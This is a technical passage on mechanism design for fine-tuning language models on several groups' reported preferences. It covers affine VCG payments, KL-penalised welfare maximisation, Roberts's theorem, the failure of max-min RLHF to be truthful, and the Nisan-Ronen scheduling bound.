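uᵢ = wᵢ v(π; rᵢ) − pᵢ = [wᵢ v(π; rᵢ) + W₋ᵢ(π)] − W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ)

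The expression in square brackets is the developer's whole objective, calculated with group i's true rewards and true size. The last term depends only on the initial model and the other groups' reports, so group i can't influence it. The group therefore wants the developer to train whichever model maximises the expression in brackets. If the group reports truthfully, the SW-Max rule trains that model, so the group can't gain by lying.

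On the price list described earlier, model π therefore costs group i W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(π).

The proof holds whether or not the other groups are honest, because the bracket contains whatever they reported. It covers lies about both size and rewards. It also doesn't depend on the shape of the penalty, so it holds for total variation as well as for smooth penalties.

The proof requires the developer to fix the penalty before seeing the reports. Developers often adjust λ by trial and error until the trained model looks good. If they did this after reading the reports, group i could influence the penalty as well as the model, and so could affect the last term. The proof also requires training to find the true maximum. Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG for their advertising auction because finding the exact optimum over language models is intractable.

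### Why an honest group never ends with a loss

The affine payment pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(π) is never negative, because π₋ᵢ maximises W₋ᵢ. A group pays nothing if the model would have been the same without its report, as happens when the group gives every response the same reward.

To prove individual rationality, write W for the whole objective when group i is honest, so that W(π) = wᵢ v(π; rᵢ) + W₋ᵢ(π). The trained model π maximises W, so W(π) is at least W(π₋ᵢ). It follows that

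uᵢ = W(π) − W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) ≥ W(π₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = wᵢ v(π₋ᵢ; rᵢ) ≥ 0

Only the last inequality requires non-negative rewards. If no response has a negative reward, the average reward can't be negative.

The term before the final zero is the value group i would get from the model trained without it. An honest group therefore does at least as well by joining and paying as it would by staying out and using the other groups' model for free. In the running example, group 1 ends up with 0.600, but would get 0.561 from the model trained without it. Group 2 ends up with 0.476, but would get 0.354 by staying out.

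This comparison holds even if rewards can be negative, but individual rationality may then fail. For example, subtracting 1 from both of group 2's rewards gives (−1, 0). The trained model and the bill stay the same, and group 2's utility falls to −0.524. Group 2 still prefers this to the model trained without it, which is worth −0.646, but it would stay out if it could avoid using either model.

### The bills in the running example

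Without group 1, the developer's objective reaches 0.620, which is group 2's value of 0.731 minus a penalty of 0.111. Group 1 pays the difference between 0.620 and what the same objective comes to once it has joined:

| | Group 1 is honest | Group 1 reports (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.401 | 0.500 |
| Value to group 2 | 0.599 | 0.500 |
| Penalty | 0.020 | 0 |
| Objective without group 1's valuation | 0.579 | 0.500 |
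| Group 1's payment | 0.041 | 0.120 |
| True value to group 1 | 0.641 | 0.700 |
| Group 1's utility | 0.600 | 0.580 |

The lie raises the model's value to group 1 by 0.059 but raises the group's payment by 0.079. The group therefore loses 0.020, exactly as much as the developer's objective falls (from 1.220 to 1.200). Under the affine payment, a group that lies bears the whole loss its lie causes.

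If both groups are honest, group 2 pays 0.123, three times what group 1 pays, because it moves the model further. Including group 2 lowers the probability of A from 0.646 to 0.401, a change of 0.245, while including group 1 raises it from 0.269 to 0.401, a change of 0.132. Together the groups pay 0.164, which is unrelated to the cost of training.

### Honest utility under the KL penalty

With the KL penalty, an honest group's utility has a simple formula. The trained model is π(x) = π₀(x) exp(R(x)/λ)/Z, where R(x) is the total reward of response x and Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(R(x)/λ) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives

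λ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) = R(x) − λ log Z

Averaging the left-hand side under π gives the penalty. The objective is the average of R(x) minus this penalty, so the averages of R(x) cancel, and the objective's maximum value is λ log Z.

In the same way, W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) equals λ log Z₋ᵢ, where Z₋ᵢ uses the total reward R₋ᵢ of the other groups. Group i's honest utility is the difference between the two maxima, λ log(Z/Z₋ᵢ). Because R(x) = R₋ᵢ(x) + wᵢ rᵢ(x), each term of Z is the matching term of Z₋ᵢ multiplied by exp(wᵢ rᵢ(x)/λ). Dividing the terms of Z₋ᵢ by their sum gives the probabilities π₋ᵢ(x), so

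uᵢ = λ log Σₓ π₋ᵢ(x) exp(wᵢ rᵢ(x)/λ)

This quantity is λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(wᵢ rᵢ(x)/λ) over the responses of the model trained without the group. For group 1, the average is 0.269 × e¹ + 0.731 × e⁰·⁴ = 1.822, and its logarithm is 0.600.

This is the convex function G of θ = wᵢrᵢ that Rochet's theorem requires, with the constant C now equal to −λ log Z₋ᵢ.

Other penalties also give a convex function, though its formula is usually more complicated. An honest group's utility is the maximum over all models π of Σₓ π(x)θ(x) + W₋ᵢ(π), minus a constant, so it is again the upper surface of a collection of planes.

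The KL formula also shows how bills grow with size. If wᵢ is small compared with λ, the formula and the valuation give approximately

pᵢ ≈ wᵢ² × (variance of rᵢ under π₋ᵢ) / (2λ)

The group's payment is about half the value it gains by joining. Group 1, for example, gains 0.079 and pays 0.041. A group with more varied rewards pays more, because it has a stronger preference about which responses the model gives.

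The payment grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so a group of three pays about nine times as much as a group of one with the same rewards. It pays 0.384 in total, or 0.128 per member instead of 0.041. Larger groups pay more per member only up to a point, because group 1's total payment can't exceed 1.313, the harm done by a model that always produces A, no matter how many members the group has.

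### The same payments in the study of privacy

The formula predates its use in fine-tuning. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, studied a rule that draws one outcome at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε/2 × total value). McSherry and Talwar had proposed rules of this kind to protect privacy. If each participant's values lie between 0 and 1, changing one report changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The rule is only approximately truthful without payments, so Huang and Kannan added payments that make it exactly truthful.

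If the initial model gives every response the same probability, each group has one member and λ = 2/ε, then their rule produces the same probabilities as an SW-Max rule with the KL penalty, and their payments equal the affine payments. A stronger penalty therefore gives more privacy. The privacy guarantee covers only a single draw, but a fine-tuned model that answers many requests can reveal more about the reports used to train it.

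Huang and Kannan's proof comes from physics. The probability that the particles of a gas are in a given state falls exponentially as the energy of that state rises. This distribution, called the Gibbs measure, minimises free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy (leaving out a physical constant). If we replace energy with minus the total reward and temperature with λ, minimising free energy becomes maximising welfare with an entropy bonus. An honest group's utility is then the amount by which its rewards lower the minimum free energy.

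As λ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the payment becomes the ordinary VCG payment. The survey *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore calls the rule and its payments the Exponential VCG Mechanism.

Huang and Kannan note that their mechanism is individually rational only on average, and the same caution applies to fine-tuning. Group 2 pays 0.123 for a model worth 0.599 to it on average, but if it used the model once and got response A, it would have paid for something worthless to it. This risk is small for a group that uses the model thousands of times.

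### Tests with synthetic groups

Sun and colleagues tested the affine payment first in a synthetic game without a language model. The game has five groups and ten outcomes. In each of 100,000 samples, they drew the groups' rewards for each outcome uniformly between 0 and 1, normalised them, and drew group sizes between 1 and 10. Group 1 then overstated its reward for its favourite outcome by ε and understated its reward for its least-liked outcome by the same amount, while the other groups were honest. The average effects on group 1 were:

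| Size of the lie, ε | Change in value before payment | Change in utility after payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.00107 | −0.00001 |
| 0.01 | +0.00867 | −0.00082 |
| 0.02 | +0.01367 | −0.00237 |
| 0.05 | +0.01798 | −0.00532 |
| 0.1 | +0.01815 | −0.00559 |

The lie is profitable at every size without payments, but with them the increase in payment always exceeds the increase in value. For ε = 0.1, the payment rises by about 0.024 and the value by only 0.018.

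For small lies, the gain in value grows roughly in proportion to ε, but the loss of utility grows roughly in proportion to ε². We should expect this when honesty maximises a smooth utility function, because utility is almost flat near its maximum. The payments therefore discourage large lies much more strongly than small ones. A group that misreports by 0.001 loses almost nothing, so even a slight outside incentive to misreport could outweigh that loss.

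### Tests with a language model

The second set of tests used Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. Sun and colleagues set up two games, each with two groups. In the first, the model acted as an assistant, and one group wanted harmless answers while the other wanted humorous ones. In the second, it summarised Reddit posts, and one group cared about the summary's faithfulness while the other cared about its overall quality. A separate reward model represented each group's preferences. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

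To reduce computation, Sun and colleagues trained one model on each reward model and merged the trained models in different proportions, a technique called Rewarded Soups. They then used the training rule, with a KL penalty, to choose the best model from this finite set.

Group 1 tried two kinds of lie. In the first, it multiplied its size by a factor α, which requires no knowledge of the other group. In the second, it reported the rewards

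βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂

With β = 1, the group reports its true rewards. With β = 1.5, it reports 1.5 times its own rewards minus half of the other group's, so it lowers its reported rewards for responses that the other group likes. To do this, it has to know something about the other group's preferences.

Both lies made the model more valuable to group 1 but also raised the affine payment. Honesty gave the highest utility for all three combinations of sizes in both games.

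Sun and colleagues also simulated games with three groups, which value helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Here they used scores from an earlier paper on combining several objectives. In one game the groups have 3, 2 and 1 members, and group 1, which values helpfulness, misreports its size:

| Claimed size as a multiple of the true size | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
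| Value to group 1 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 2.66 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Group 1's utility after payment | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Social welfare | 2.51 | 2.94 | 3.08 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

These numbers illustrate the proof of truthfulness. Social welfare minus group 1's utility is 2.51 in every column, apart from rounding. Group 1 can't influence this difference, so its utility is highest exactly where social welfare is highest.

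A group can lose much more by lying. When the groups have 4, 5 and 3 members, group 1 can raise its value from 1.05 to 3.54 by claiming twice its true size, but its utility falls from 0.43 to −1.83. If it claims one and a half times its true size, the rule picks the same model as it would under a truthful report, and so charges the same price.

The three-group simulations seem to test ordinary VCG payments more than the extended version. When group 1 claims three times its size in the first game, its value and social welfare are both 3.00, so any penalty must be too small to show at two decimal places.

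It is also unsurprising that honesty came out best in all these games, because the proof holds for any fixed set of models, provided the developer finds the best one in the set and calculates the payments over the same set. A profitable lie would have pointed to a mistake in the code. The tests add evidence that, when there are no charges, simple lies benefit the liar with real reward models.

That evidence is fairly narrow. With Llama 2, the search covered only two families of lies, and the rule could choose only among merged models. The set of models also seems to have stayed the same whatever group 1 reported. In a real service, the developer would train the models to be merged on the reported rewards, so a lie could change the set, and the proof would no longer apply. Llama 2 7B is also small and old by current standards. The proof doesn't depend on the choice of language model, but the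 amount a group can gain by lying without payments may well depend on it.

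## Why test welfare-maximising rules first?

A developer who wants honest reports has good reason to start with rules that maximise welfare. The affine payment always makes these rules truthful, and ordinary fine-tuning already maximises an objective of the right form. Both reasons apply well to language models. A third reason is a 1979 theorem that almost no other rule is implementable if groups may have any preferences at all. This is a much weaker reason for language models, because the theorem's assumptions mostly don't fit them.

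### A whole class of rules that pass

SW-Max rules are affine maximisers that give every group's valuation a weight of 1. In general, an affine maximiser picks the model π with the highest value of

Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ v(π; rᵢ) − c(π)

The developer fixes the weights aᵢ and the term c(π), such as a penalty, before seeing any reports. No weight is negative, and at least one is positive.

A group with a positive weight pays

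pᵢ = (W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(π)) / aᵢ

where W₋ᵢ is again the objective without group i's valuation, now with the weights included. Dividing by aᵢ converts the loss into the group's own money, and honesty is then the group's best choice for the same reason as before.

This works because the objective is a sum with a separate term for each group's valuation. Sun and colleagues point out that the method doesn't cover objectives that can't be split this way, such as the product of the groups' valuations or the value to the worst-off group.

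The one exception concerns groups with zero weight. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, describe a rule that picks group 1's favourite and breaks ties by choosing the one group 2 likes least. The rule maximises group 1's value, so it is an affine maximiser with weights 1 and 0. But group 2 has an incentive to lie about what it dislikes, and no payments can remove it. The remedy is to require that the tie-breaking method be implementable too. SW-Max rules avoid the problem because they give every group a positive weight.

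### The objective developers already use

Because valuations are linear in the model's probabilities, the weighted sum of the groups' valuations equals the model's value under one combined reward vector, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢrᵢ. The developer can therefore add up the weighted reward models and run ordinary RLHF on the total.

The match is exact only if the weights stay fixed. If the developer first rescales each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, the report (1, 0.4) becomes (1, 0). This effectively gives a group more weight when it reports a milder preference. The rule is then no longer an affine maximiser of the reported rewards, so the developer can't assume that the affine payment makes it truthful.

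### What Roberts proved

In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved a counterpart to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for settings with payments. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state it for a rule that picks one outcome from a finite set, with these assumptions:

- There are at least three outcomes.
- Each group may attach any real number to each outcome as its value.
- The rule is deterministic, and every outcome wins for some set of reports.

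If such a rule is implementable, there are non-negative weights aᵢ, not all zero, and a fixed number c(x) for each outcome x, such that the rule always picks an outcome that maximises

Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ(x) − c(x)

where vᵢ(x) is group i's value for x. So the rule must be an affine maximiser. Roberts also claimed the converse, which is true apart from the problem with zero weights.

Dictatorship is the special case in which only one group has a positive weight and the fixed numbers are all equal. Payments thus enlarge the set of truthful rules from dictatorships to all weighted sums, but no further. Rochet's theorem gives a developer a way to test a rule, and this theorem adds a description of the rules that pass.

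With only two outcomes, many more rules can be made truthful. Majority voting among three groups is truthful without payments, but it isn't an affine maximiser. Two groups with a slight preference for A outvote a third that prefers B, however strongly the third feels. A weighted sum could ignore the strength of the third group's preference only by giving that group zero weight. The same reasoning applies to the other two groups, so every weight would have to be zero.

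### How the proof works

Roberts's proof is hard to follow. Dobzinski and Nisan call it "somewhat 'magical'" in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem* and offer a proof divided into separate modules. *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, by Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, gives two more. Carbajal and colleagues model their own argument, which has three main steps, on one of these two.

The first step is to show that if the rule picks x under one set of reports and y under another, then at least one group's gap (its value for x minus its value for y) is at least as large under the first set as under the second. Suppose instead that every group's gap is larger under the second set. Because valuations are unrestricted, there is a third set of reports in which each group's gap lies between its two earlier values and all other outcomes are much worse. If the groups' reports change one at a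 time from the first set to the third, x gains on every other outcome at each change, so by weak monotonicity the rule must keep picking x. By the same argument, starting from the second set, the rule must keep picking y. The rule would then have to pick both x and y under the third set, which is impossible.

For each pair of outcomes x and y, the combinations of gaps at which x can beat y form a region in a space with one dimension per group. If x can beat y at one combination of gaps, and y can beat z at another, then x can beat z at the sum of the two. The proof needs a third outcome for this step. By comparing pairs in this way, one can show that all the regions are shifted copies of one another.

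The last step shows that this common region is convex. Apart from their shared boundary, the region and its mirror image fill the whole space, so the boundary must be flat. The direction perpendicular to it gives the weights aᵢ, and the shifts between regions give the fixed numbers c(x). With only two outcomes, the boundary need not be flat, which is why majority voting can be truthful without maximising a weighted sum of this kind.

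### Where the theorem applies to language models

The theorem applies directly if rewards are unrestricted and the developer makes the model always give the same response to a prompt, chosen from at least three. With unrestricted rewards, it also applies to a fixed menu of three or more models if no model's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', because the rewards can then give the models any set of values. A few separately trained models would normally meet this condition, since there are far more possible responses than models.

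But Sun and colleagues normalise rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and under that restriction payments can make other rules truthful too. Mishra and Sen give an example, which they credit to Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu, with two groups and three outcomes, here responses A, B and C. If group 1 values C at least 0.5 more than B, the rule picks C. Otherwise it subtracts 1.5 from A's total reward and picks the response with the highest total.

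Group 2 can't affect the outcome in the first case, so it has no reason to lie. If group 2 values B at least 0.5 more than C, group 1 chooses between B and C and pays 0.5 more for C. In all other cases, the usual affine payments work.

The rule isn't an affine maximiser. When the groups disagree mildly about B and C, the group with the larger gap wins, so an affine maximiser would need equal weights. Equal weights would select B if group 1 prefers C by 0.6 and group 2 prefers B by 0.9, but the rule picks C. With unrestricted values, group 1 could want A so much that A competed with both B and C, and the rule could no longer treat B and C separately. With rewards between 0 and 1, A's reduced total cannot exceed 0.5, which is too low to interfere. The rule depends only on differences between rewards, so it also works under maximum normalisation if ties go against A.

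### Extensions to narrower preferences

Mishra and Sen recover a version of Roberts's theorem for bounded values by adding a condition called neutrality. A neutral rule treats all outcomes alike, so if everyone's values for two outcomes change places, so do the outcomes' chances of winning. Their example is a city planner choosing between an opera house, a school and a park, with no preference of her own. If there are at least three outcomes, and each group's values can be anything in some open interval, every neutral and implementable rule maximises a weighted sum of the groups' values. If the rule also treats all groups alike, the weights are equal. (For this second result, values run from zero up to some limit, which may be infinite.)

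Because only differences between rewards matter, the main result also holds under maximum normalisation, at least for groups of known size whose lowest reward is above zero. However, neutrality is hard to satisfy in fine-tuning. A penalty for moving away from the initial model generally violates it, because the penalty favours responses that the model already tends to give.

Carbajal and colleagues also extend the theorem to infinitely many outcomes, provided the domain is rich enough to meet two conditions. The simpler one, elevation of pairs, is roughly that for any two outcomes, a group can have a preference that makes every other outcome less attractive by comparison. The other, flexibility, is a similar condition on pairs and triples of outcomes that also lets the gaps between them take any value. Under these conditions, an implementable rule with at least three possible outcomes must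 be an affine maximiser with suitable tie-breaking. Both conditions hold when the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as the set of all distributions over a finite list of responses, and a group's value can be any continuous function on that space.

If groups could care about variety or rare disasters in any continuous way, the theorem would therefore cover every training rule with at least three possible models. But Sun and colleagues assume that value is linear in the probabilities, so elevation of pairs fails. For example, the value of a model that produces A and B equally often is always halfway between the values of a model that always produces A and one that always produces B. No preference can therefore make both of those models less attractive relative to the even mixture.

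Truthful rules can behave strangely when preferences are narrow, as another example from Carbajal and colleagues shows. Three people each want one unit of a good and care only about their own unit. Each person gets a unit if their value for it exceeds the sum of the other two people's values minus 10, and pays that threshold. Honesty is optimal because the payment doesn't depend on the person's own report. All three get a unit if everyone values it at 9, but nobody gets one if everyone values it at 11.

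### Averaging two truthful rules

With linear valuations, a developer can easily build an implementable rule that isn't an affine maximiser. The developer trains one model with weights (2, 1) for the two groups and another with weights (1, 2), then tosses a fair coin for each request to decide which model answers. Each group pays the average of its two affine payments, so its utility is the average of its utilities under the two rules. Honest reporting maximises its utility under each rule, so it also maximises the average.

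To see that no single weighted sum produces the same results, suppose there are two responses, an even initial split between them, a KL penalty with λ = 1, and one member in each group.

| Group 1's rewards | Group 2's rewards | A with weights (2, 1) | A with weights (1, 2) | A on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.806 |
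| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

Under an affine maximiser, the probability of A depends only on the weighted sum of the two groups' preferences for A over B, apart from ties, and never falls as that sum rises. In the first two rows, one group prefers A by 1 and the other is indifferent, and the probability is the same whichever group prefers A. Since the averaged rule responds to every change in either group's preference, the two weights would have to be equal. But with equal weights, the third row has the same weighted sum as the first but a different probability, so the averaged rule is not an affine maximiser.

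A tie can't explain the difference. If group 2 in the first row preferred A very slightly, the weighted sum would be higher than in the third row, but A's probability would still be close to 0.806. The choice of penalty can't explain it either, because the argument holds for any fixed term c(π). The example also doesn't depend on having only two responses. With three equally likely responses and groups that care only how often the model produces A, the corresponding averages are 0.682 and 0.691.

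In the first row, group 1 would pay 0.164 under the first set of weights and 0.111 under the second, so the developer charges it 0.137. Group 2 is indifferent and pays nothing.

The same argument works for any number of implementable rules, mixed in any proportions the developer fixes in advance. Roberts's theorem therefore gives no reason to presume that a training rule is not implementable just because it doesn't maximise a weighted sum. For language models, the main reason to start with SW-Max rules is convenience, since the payments are already known and the training method exists.

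### Groups that are willing to pay more

Measuring welfare in money raises an objection to maximising it at all. A group that would pay more for the same improvement counts for more in the sum, whether it cares more or is just richer. Normalised rewards hide these differences in willingness to pay, but they return if groups report what a response is worth to them in money.

Suppose group 1 values A at 3 and B at 0, in money, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. With an even initial split and a KL penalty with λ = 1, the SW-Max rule produces A with probability 0.881. Group 1 pays 0.829 to the developer. Group 2 receives none of this money, and the model is worth 0.119 to it instead of the 0.731 it would have been worth without group 1.

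If the developer knows that group 1 would pay three times as much only because it is three times as rich, the developer can give group 1 a weight of 1/3. The groups then have equal influence, and the model stays at its even split. Group 1 pays 0.360 and group 2 pays 0.120. Each group's presence lowers the weighted objective by the same amount, but each unit of the objective is worth three times as much in group 1's money. If the developer calculated all of group 1's payments without dividing by the weight, group 1 would pay only 0.120 when it reports truthfully, and it would gain by tripling its reported rewards to cancel the weight.

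Fixed weights thus let a developer decide how much each group should count without giving up truthfulness. The weights have to be based on information that a group can't change by what it reports, such as published budgets. If the developer asked group 1 whether it was rich, the group would deny it, because passing as poor would restore its full weight and raise its utility from 1.140 to 1.814. Nor could the developer infer wealth from the reported preferences, since a report of (3, 0) could come from a rich group with a mild preference or a poor group with an intense one.

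A single weight per group also can't correct for differences in income among the group's members. It can't correct summation normalisation's bias towards narrow tastes either, because that bias depends on the tastes each group reports. If a developer gave extra weight to groups with many favourites, every group would have a reason to claim more of them.

A fixed weight also can't help if a pound becomes harder to part with as the bill rises, because the right correction would then depend on the payment. Utility is then no longer quasi-linear, and the proof that affine payments work no longer holds. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts's theorem to a class of such preferences called parallel domains. It adds two requirements, that honest participants never lose by taking part and that nobody receives a subsidy. With at least three outcomes and no further restriction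 within the class, the only implementable deterministic rules that can reach every outcome are affine maximisers of willingness to pay. In that setting, a developer who objects to counting willingness to pay can change the weights but can't use another measure of how much people care instead.

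## Can fairness and voting rules be implemented?

Many proposals for fairer fine-tuning don't maximise a sum of valuations. Max-min rules help whichever group is worst off, Nash welfare multiplies the groups' valuations together, and other rules use only the order in which groups rank the responses. Sun and colleagues note that the affine payment doesn't cover max-min rules or Nash welfare. Rochet's condition tests whether any other payment could make these rules truthful, and most of them fail it once there are three possible responses.

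In the examples that follow, each group has one member and the developer knows this, unless the text says otherwise.

### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the problem that a single reward model trained on everyone's feedback mostly learns the majority's taste. In one of their tests, 80 per cent of the simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but long. Their alternative chooses the model π that maximises

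minᵢ v(π; rᵢ) − D(π‖π₀)

where D is a KL penalty. The algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current model and takes a training step towards that group's reward model. With Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and ten majority users for every minority user, ordinary RLHF beat the base model on 45 to 46 per cent of prompts by the minority's standards, against 56 to 60 per cent for the max-min method. (The test used 50 prompts, and GPT-4 played the part of the users.)

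A group that knows this algorithm has a reason to look badly off. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and no penalty for now. Group 2 reports (0, 1, 0.5). Suppose group 1 likes C as much as A and reports (1, 0, 1). C is then at least as good as A for both groups, so the model mixes only B and C. If C has probability c, group 1 gets c and group 2 gets (1 − c) + 0.5c = 1 − 0.5c. The lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at c = 2/3.

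Now suppose group 1 reports (1, 0, 0.6), so that it values C less. The best model still mixes B and C, but group 1 now gets only 0.6c. Setting 0.6c = 1 − 0.5c gives c = 10/11. The more group 1 values C, the less often the best model produces it, because group 1 then needs fewer Cs to match the other group.

This violates weak monotonicity. A group with rewards (1, 0, 1) gets 2/3 from its own model and would get 10/11 from the other, so honesty costs it 8/33. A group with rewards (1, 0, 0.6) gets 6/11 from its own model and would get 0.6 × 2/3 = 2/5 from the other, so honesty gains it 8/55. The cycle adds up to

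−8/33 + 8/55 = −16/165 ≈ −0.097

To stop the lie, the developer would have to charge at least 0.242 more for the report (1, 0, 0.6) than for (1, 0, 1). But a group whose rewards really are (1, 0, 0.6) would report (1, 0, 1) instead if the difference were more than 0.145, so no payment rule can prevent both lies.

*MPO* (2025) describes a link between max-min training and ordinary weighted sums that helps to explain the failure. For any fixed weights, the weighted sum of the groups' rewards has a maximum, and the max-min rule amounts to using the weights that make this maximum as low as possible. In the example, those weights are 5/11 for group 1 and 6/11 for group 2 when group 1 reports (1, 0, 0.6), and 1/3 and 2/3 when it reports (1, 0, 1). Affine payments work because the weights stay fixed, but under the max-min rule group 1 changes its own weight whenever it changes its report.

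### Adding a penalty

A small penalty changes the two trained models only slightly, so the cycle stays negative. With a KL penalty and an initial model that gives each response probability 1/3, the results are:

| λ | Probability of C, report (1, 0, 0.6) | Probability of C, report (1, 0, 1) | Sum of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.667 | −0.097 |
| 0.02 | 0.833 | 0.667 | −0.067 |
| 0.05 | 0.571 | 0.665 | 0.038 |
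| 0.1 | 0.449 | 0.630 | 0.072 |

So a moderate penalty makes this pair of reports pass, but the rule still fails the symmetry test for smooth rules. Suppose group 1 reports (1, 0, 0.5) and group 2 reports (0, 1, 0.5). The reports are mirror images, so the model stays at its even split whatever λ is, and each group gets 0.5.

Suppose group 1 raises its reported reward for C by a small amount h. If both groups' weights stayed at 1/2, training would move a little probability to C, taking h/(18λ) of it from B. But group 1 then appears better off than group 2 by h/3. To make them equal again, the rule moves h/6 of probability from A to B, which lowers group 1's value and raises group 2's by the same amount. The probability of B therefore changes by h/6 − h/(18λ) in total.

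If group 1 instead raises its reward for B by h, the probability of C falls by h/(18λ). The rule again has to bring the two groups level, but it moves probability only between A and B, so the probability of C doesn't change further. An implementable rule would have equal cross-effects, but these differ by 1/6 per unit of reward whatever the value of λ, so no KL penalty makes the max-min rule implementable here.

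### Why two responses are easier

With two responses and maximum normalisation, the max-min rule without a penalty does pass. Write group 1's rewards as (1, 1 − s), where s measures how strongly it prefers A, and group 2's as (1 − u, 1), where u measures how strongly it prefers B. If the model produces A with probability q, group 1 gets 1 − s(1 − q) and group 2 gets 1 − uq. These are equal when

q = s/(s + u)

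This rises with s. If group 1 prefers B as well, the model always produces B, so q is zero there. The probability of A therefore never falls as group 1's preference for A grows, and on a single scale nothing more is needed. (If group 2 prefers A instead, the same calculation works with the responses exchanged.)

Suppose group 2 reports (0, 1) and group 1 would pay nothing if it were indifferent. If group 1 reports (1, 0.4), A gets a probability of 0.375 and group 1 pays 0.095 by Myerson's formula. If it reports (1, 0), A gets a probability of 0.5 and group 1 pays 0.193. A group with true rewards (1, 0.4) therefore ends up with 0.530 after payment if it is honest and 0.507 if it exaggerates.

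Normalisation is essential to this result. It fixes each group's best reward at 1, so a group with a stronger preference always has a lower reward for its second choice, looks worse off and gets more help. Without normalisation, a group can look badly off while having only a weak preference. If group 2 still reports (0, 1), the report (1, 0.3) gives A a probability of 0.412, and (0.6, 0) gives it 0.625, even though the preference for A falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The cycle adds up to 0.1 × (0.412 − 0.625) = −0.021.

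Under summation normalisation, two groups that disagree always get an even split, so only the direction of a group's preference matters. The rule is then implementable too, provided the developer never breaks ties against a stronger preference.

The group sizes also have to be public, because the max-min rule compares rewards per member and ignores size. Suppose group 2 has rewards (0, 1), and group 1 could be either three people with rewards (1, 0.6) each or one person with rewards (1, 0). The three people care more about A in total, by 1.2 against 1, but they get A with probability 0.286, compared with 0.5 for the one person. The cycle sum is negative, 0.2 × (0.286 − 0.5) = −0.043, so no payments can make the groups honest about both size and rewards.

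### The scheduling problem

Economists and computer scientists have long known that max-min goals are hard to implement with payments. The classic case is the scheduling problem that Nisan and Ronen posed in 1999. A designer has to divide a list of tasks among n machines with different owners. Machine i needs time tᵢⱼ for task j, and only its owner knows tᵢⱼ. Owners dislike work, so the designer pays them. The designer wants to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes. This is a max-min goal because it means doing the best for the machine with the heaviest workload.

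The VCG mechanism gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it. This minimises the total time worked, but the last task may finish much later than necessary. Suppose there are n tasks, machine 1 needs one hour for each, and every other machine needs one hour and a second. VCG gives all the tasks to machine 1, which takes n hours, whereas giving each task to a different machine would take one hour and a second. The makespan, or time until the last task finishes, is about n times the best possible, and it is never more than n times.

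*A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (2020) reports that Nisan and Ronen showed that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee less than twice the best makespan, even for two machines. A short version of the argument uses only weak monotonicity. Suppose each of two machines needs one hour for every task. One of them, say machine 2, gets k tasks, at least half of the total. Now suppose machine 1's times fall almost to zero for the tasks it has and rise very slightly for the others. Weak monotonicity forces the mechanism to leave machine 1 with the same tasks, so machine 2 still works for k hours. But machine 1 is now almost idle and could take half of machine 2's tasks, which would reduce the makespan to about k/2.

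Nisan and Ronen conjectured that the true bound is n, which would mean that no truthful mechanism has a better guarantee than VCG. Over two decades, researchers raised the proved bound from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to one that grows at least in proportion to √n. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) established the full bound of n, which holds even if the mechanism has unlimited computing time.

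In their proof, Christodoulou and colleagues look for n − 1 tasks that one machine, the root, could do. Each of the other machines could do exactly one of these tasks, in time z, so together they could finish them all by time z. (All other times are so long that no reasonable mechanism would use them.) The mechanism has a threshold for each task, the longest time the root can report and still receive that task when its times for the others are zero. The researchers show that, for some choice of tasks, the thresholds add up to nearly (n − 1)z and the root keeps every task even if it reports times just below all the thresholds at once. The root then works for nearly (n − 1)z. Adding one more task that only the root can do, in time z, brings the ratio to n.

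With many machines, randomness can roughly halve the loss but not reduce it further. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a mechanism that is truthful on average over its coin tosses and guarantees a ratio of (n + 5)/2. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) gives a lower bound of (n + 1)/2.

These numbers don't carry over to fine-tuning, because in scheduling the owner of a machine cares only about its own tasks and task times have no upper limit. In both settings, though, the difficulty arises when private information has several dimensions. If each machine has a single private speed, truthful mechanisms can reach the best makespan exactly, just as the max-min rule works with two responses. Restricting the range of reports doesn't remove the difficulty. Even if every task time is one of two known values, no truthful mechanism can guarantee a makespan below 11/10 times the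 best possible, though a mechanism by Lavi and Swamy guarantees at most twice the best.

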